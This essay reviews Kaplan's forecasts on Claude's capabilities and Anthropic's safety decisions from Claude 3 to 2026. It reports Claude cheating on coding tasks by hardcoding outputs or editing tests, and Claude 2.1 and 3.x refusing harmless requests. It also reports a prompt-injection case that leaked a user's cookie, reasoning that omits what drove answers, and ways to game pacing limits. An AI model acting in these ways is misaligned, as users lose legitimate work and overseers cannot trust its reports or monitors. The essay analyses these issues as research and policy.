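Kaplan's forecasts held up best in coding. Claude Fable 5 solved 95% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 33% for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. Claude also remained competitive with its rivals. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on Epoch AI's index of software engineering tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 164. Agents had improved too, in the view of Josh Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. When he tried OpenAI's agent Operator in a class in spring 2025, it managed to order cookies, but he had to step in several times, including when it tried to have them delivered to Portugal. After spending more time with Claude Code that winter, Joseph (2026) thought agents had passed the "interesting demo" stage.

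Computer use also improved quickly, after a slow start. In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast that coding agents were roughly where he had predicted a year earlier, but that he had expected computer use to be a little better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come close to 30% on OSWorld, and Claude 4 passed 40% by the middle of the year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 61% by October, according to AIGazine. CalcSnippets' *Claude's Computer Use Jump to 72.5 Percent on OSWorld* reported that Anthropic announced a score of 72.5%, about the human level, in February 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% that June.

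Those figures overstate how well Claude can use a computer through its screen. Most OSWorld tasks take a person a few minutes and fewer than ten steps, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*. A model can do about 15% of the tasks by typing commands alone, and another 30% largely by writing short programs. The test's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

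A harder version, OSWorld 2.0, leaves more room for improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% on it when every checkpoint in a task had to pass, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). Speed is still a problem for the whole field. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task.

Kaplan's forecast of longer tasks has also held. Doubling every seven months would make tasks a little over five times longer between June 2025 and November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest Claude took 30 hours in pre-release testing to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. It is also the kind of task on which Kaplan said RL works best, because a computer can verify every step.

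Ordinary paid work is a harder test of Kaplan's "new era", and agents made progress on it later. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%, a year after Kaplan's interview with WIRED. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is very fast progress, but the best agent's work was still worse than the professional's on more than half of the projects.

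Epoch AI applied a stricter standard by giving models tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard for Epoch's staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82% of the available marks, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models had averaged 65% a month earlier. Two Claude models did reach the level of an outside contractor in analysing a data centre.

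Kaplan advised the founders at Y Combinator to look for uses where being right 70% or 80% of the time was good enough, because other work would need 99.9%. The average of 82% without a single pass fits that distinction, and much of a researcher's job evidently needs the higher accuracy.

The Epoch results also bear on Kaplan's prediction that models would get better at noticing mistakes. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. Claude must have become better at catching errors in code to finish the long jobs it now does, but it has improved less at work without a clear right answer. Kaplan warned of this weakness in June 2025, when he said AI models are not much better at judging work than at producing it, so people would have to check the models' work. None of these tests measures whether a model knows when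 to ask the user for help, and his forecast on that point was too vague to score.

Kaplan's prediction that Claude would learn how a user's organisation works was slow to come true. Five months after making it to MIT Technology Review, he still listed that knowledge among the things AI lacked. His prediction that Claude would reason only when it helps came true in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet let developers set how much the model thinks, but Anthropic didn't introduce a mode in which the model decides this itself until Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

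Kaplan's boldest forecast, human-level AI in two to three years, won't come due until sometime between spring 2027 and spring 2028. He hasn't said how to test whether a model qualifies. Judged on checkable work such as code and proofs, Claude already performs at or above the level of most professionals, but it has not yet met Epoch's standard for its own staff on any task.

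## How was safety weighed against capability at each release?

Three months before Claude 3 came out, Kaplan set out Anthropic's case for building advanced models in a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. He argued that many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need large models to study them. He called the choice "a balancing act", acknowledging that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology but arguing that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the most advanced ones.

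Kaplan wrote that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) implicitly required the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. He also saw the pause as an incentive, because Anthropic would have to solve the safety problem before it could scale further. He hoped that if other companies adopted similar rules, they would compete to be safer. Anthropic announced no such pause from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4. It released each model and tightened the safeguards as its test results grew more worrying.

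### Claude 3: fewer refusals and a disputed promise

Claude 2.1, the model before Claude 3, often refused harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Anthropic reported that on XSTest, a test for this fault with about 200 harmless prompts, Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% and Claude 3 Opus 9%. A model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on XSTest, so Anthropic also used real conversations that included toxic requests. It reported that Claude 3 still recognised real harm in these while refusing far fewer harmless requests.

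Anthropic rated Claude 3 at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which meant it had not found the dangerous abilities that call for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

The launch also started an argument about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, had the impression from talking to Dario Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others remembered a similar attitude at Anthropic around 2022, but nobody has produced a firm public commitment. Such a commitment would have been hard to reconcile with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic advertised as setting a new standard in reasoning, mathematics and coding.

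No one has attributed the promise to Kaplan, and in his Senate statement he instead argued against falling far behind. Amodei has since openly defended being at the front, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, though he conceded that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### Why Anthropic released computer use early

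In October 2024 Anthropic gave a similar reason for releasing computer use while Claude still failed most of its tests. In its post on developing the feature, the company wrote that it was better to add the skill while its models needed only ASL-2 safeguards than to wait for a much more dangerous model, because it could then find the safety problems before the stakes were high.

Anthropic limited the release to a public test version for developers and advised them to begin with low-risk tasks. It built classifiers, programs that sort text or behaviour into categories, to detect misuse. With the US election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

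Anthropic did learn from the early release. When it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet four months later, it adapted examples of harmful use it had seen while monitoring the feature, according to its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. It also built 176 tasks to test resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or pop-up so that the model follows them instead of the user's. In one example, Claude copied a user's private cookie, a small file that can give access to an account, into an attacker's website.

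Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted 74% of the attacks without extra protection and 88% with Anthropic's defences, which included a classifier that halts the model when it detects an attack. About 21 attacks still succeeded. Anthropic had made the tests unusually difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably lower, but an agent that reads many web pages a day gives attackers many chances.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: close to the next level

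By February 2025 Kaplan was the Responsible Scaling Officer, and he and Amodei were responsible for the final decision on the model's safety level. One team tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, and a second team criticised it. The first results were hard to interpret, so the two teams went through several extra rounds. They tested six versions of the model from different points in training, and the report to Kaplan and Amodei gave the highest score any version reached.

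They chose ASL-2. Anthropic judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds, although it had improved in every area of concern. In trials on stand-in tasks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work, people did somewhat better with the model's help. Anthropic did not repeat those trials on the final version, but checked that the final version's automated scores fell within the range of those from the version used in the trials. It also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and sped up work on them.

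Anthropic continued to reduce refusals. In training, it compared pairs of answers: if either broke its rules, the training favoured the one that broke them less, and otherwise it favoured the more helpful one. The results on a separate set of test prompts, many of them harmful or borderline, show what this gained and what it cost:

| | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 24.7% | 35.6% |
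| Appropriate refusal | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Unnecessary refusal | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Answer that broke the rules | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Unnecessary refusals fell by 10.3 percentage points while rule-breaking answers rose by 0.4, so Anthropic removed about 26 unnecessary refusals for each additional rule-breaking answer. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how harmful those answers were, which the percentages do not measure. Anthropic reversed course in one area, ambiguous questions about children. An early version was more willing to answer them than previous models were, so the company trained it further until it was about as cautious as those models.

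Extended thinking offered a possible new safety tool, because people could read the model's reasoning and look for bad intentions. This works only if the written reasoning includes what really influenced the answer. To test that, Anthropic asked multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a clue pointing to a particular option. The clue might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or a piece of grading code that gave it away. The researchers kept the cases in which Claude switched to the suggested option and calculated

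faithfulness = cases where the reasoning credited the clue / cases where Claude switched.

On average, Claude's explanations mentioned the clue 30% of the time on MMLU questions and 19% of the time on the harder GPQA ones. Some answers may have changed by chance, but that is unlikely to explain why Claude left the clue out so often. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch bad intentions when the model writes them down, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

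Anthropic showed users the reasoning anyway, to build trust and help outside researchers. It accepted that this might also help people get around the safeguards, and added a classifier to hide harmful passages.

The company also found that Claude sometimes cheated on programming tasks. After several failed attempts at a general solution, it might write code that returned the exact values needed to pass the tests, or change the tests themselves. Anthropic traced this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, in which the model had learned to collect the reward without doing the job properly. Anthropic reduced the behaviour before release but did not eliminate it, and advised developers to watch for it.

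In his Senate statement, Kaplan had described a way to avoid this kind of problem. He wrote that training a model on how it does a task, instead of only on the result, might be the most promising route to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. Rewarding a model for passing tests trains it only on the result.

### Claude Opus 4: the first ASL-3 release

The warning about the next model proved right in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that level. The main evidence came from trials, graded by biosecurity experts, that measured how much the model helped novices plan a biological weapon when its safeguards were removed. Kaplan told TIME that people did significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He said someone could try to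 make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

Kaplan said Anthropic could not rule out the risk and so wanted to "bias towards caution", though he did not say the model had definitely crossed the threshold. The model could return to ASL-2 if later tests were reassuring. This put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, which suits a danger that companies cannot test directly.

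The safeguards overlapped, so that one might stop what another missed:

- Classifiers scanned users' requests and Claude's answers, looking especially for the long chains of specific questions that someone building a biological weapon might ask.
- Anthropic removed users who repeatedly tried to jailbreak the model, meaning to trick it into ignoring its safety training.
- It paid rewards for universal jailbreaks, which defeat all the safeguards at once. By the launch one researcher had found one and received $25,000, and Anthropic had fixed the fault.
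- Stronger security protected the model against theft by criminals and other non-state groups. Anthropic considered itself still vulnerable to governments.

Kaplan said openly that Anthropic did not want to disrupt customers, and that it aimed the filters narrowly at weapons that could cause a pandemic rather than at every biological weapon that could kill. He explained that most terrorist attacks might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions. The narrow focus kept Claude useful to biologists, but Anthropic deliberately left some lesser dangers to its other defences.

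On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in Obsolete, accusing the company of dropping an earlier commitment. In September 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3, but it reached ASL-3 without publishing the full definition.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It added that the current policy did set out the abilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that these were still missing.

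Lovely was right that Anthropic had replaced a specific promise with a weaker one before the original fell due. The word "quietly" is only half fair, because Anthropic recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website but did not point it out in the main list of revisions. Anthropic also said that it could not change the policy at will, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose changes and the board must approve them. That is a real procedure, but everyone with a vote in it is part of Anthropic's leadership.

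### The promise Anthropic dropped in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its original policy, which was not to release a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Kaplan defended the change, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view, if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its influence over them.

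Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, alongside its regular Risk Reports. These give outsiders more to examine, but Anthropic does not specify in them what would make it stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the new policy ultimately relies on trust and that he saw little in it likely to bind the company. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that October that Anthropic had, among other things, dropped its commitment to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly steps the company had taken anyway, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to Claude Mythos.

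Kaplan's argument is strongest against an open-ended halt, because rivals were rarely more than a few months away and could quickly have taken Anthropic's place. It is weaker against limited commitments. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place without waiting for other companies, and Kaplan said at the time that others might follow if Anthropic could restrain itself without an economic loss. Accepting his argument also means giving up the incentive he had described to the Senate, because a company that may release a model without finished safeguards has less reason to finish them on time.

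### Kaplan's proposals for pacing AI

By late 2026 the debate had moved from individual releases to the speed of the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits, defined partly by pretraining loss, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. In his December reply, Kaplan shared the aim, which he described as avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning that AI systems build ever more capable successors while people lose control.

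He did not think loss could do the job alone, because it misses the gains from RL. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It could also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier, and possibly less safe, training afterwards. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposed three measures instead:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would count the gains from RL;
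- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, the process behind recursive self-improvement.

He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies and check the figures, since the public often cannot use the most capable models.

The two scientists' views are closer than this suggests. Pachocki had proposed using loss together with "other measurements", and had named progress outside pretraining as a difficulty. Kaplan acknowledged that loss has the advantage of forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can get a capability score only by testing a trained model, and by then someone could steal the model or use it inside the company.

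Kaplan's best examples also come from 2024 and early 2025, when loss was barely changing. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss is now falling much faster, so a loss limit would restrict companies much more than it would have then.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assessed a simple version of Pachocki's idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In this version, companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They thought it would help, but less than other measures. Like Kaplan, they worried about the training that follows pre-training, and thought existing pretrained models might already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through it.

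They also showed how a company could cheat. Loss depends on the probability given to the correct next token, so a model that gives zero probability to any word containing the letter Z has infinite loss as soon as one appears, even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

Their other objection also applies to Kaplan's plan. While a limit holds, researchers keep finding better methods that they cannot yet use, and capability can jump when the limit ends. Larsen and his colleagues expected slightly less of this build-up under a loss limit than under a cap on general capability, because companies could keep using improvements in later training. A limit based on Kaplan's first measure would therefore leave more progress unused. His third measure might reveal the build-up, but would reduce it only if companies also agreed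 to slow the research.

Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if the work is not good enough by January, and that Amodei also proposed a 14-day wait before new models can help build their successors.

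Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, and the delay is some evidence that a company can usefully slow down alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considered Amodei's plans far too modest. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China, and he wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Kaplan's evidence also suggests that delaying pretraining does not by itself stop Anthropic from making its existing models more capable through RL.
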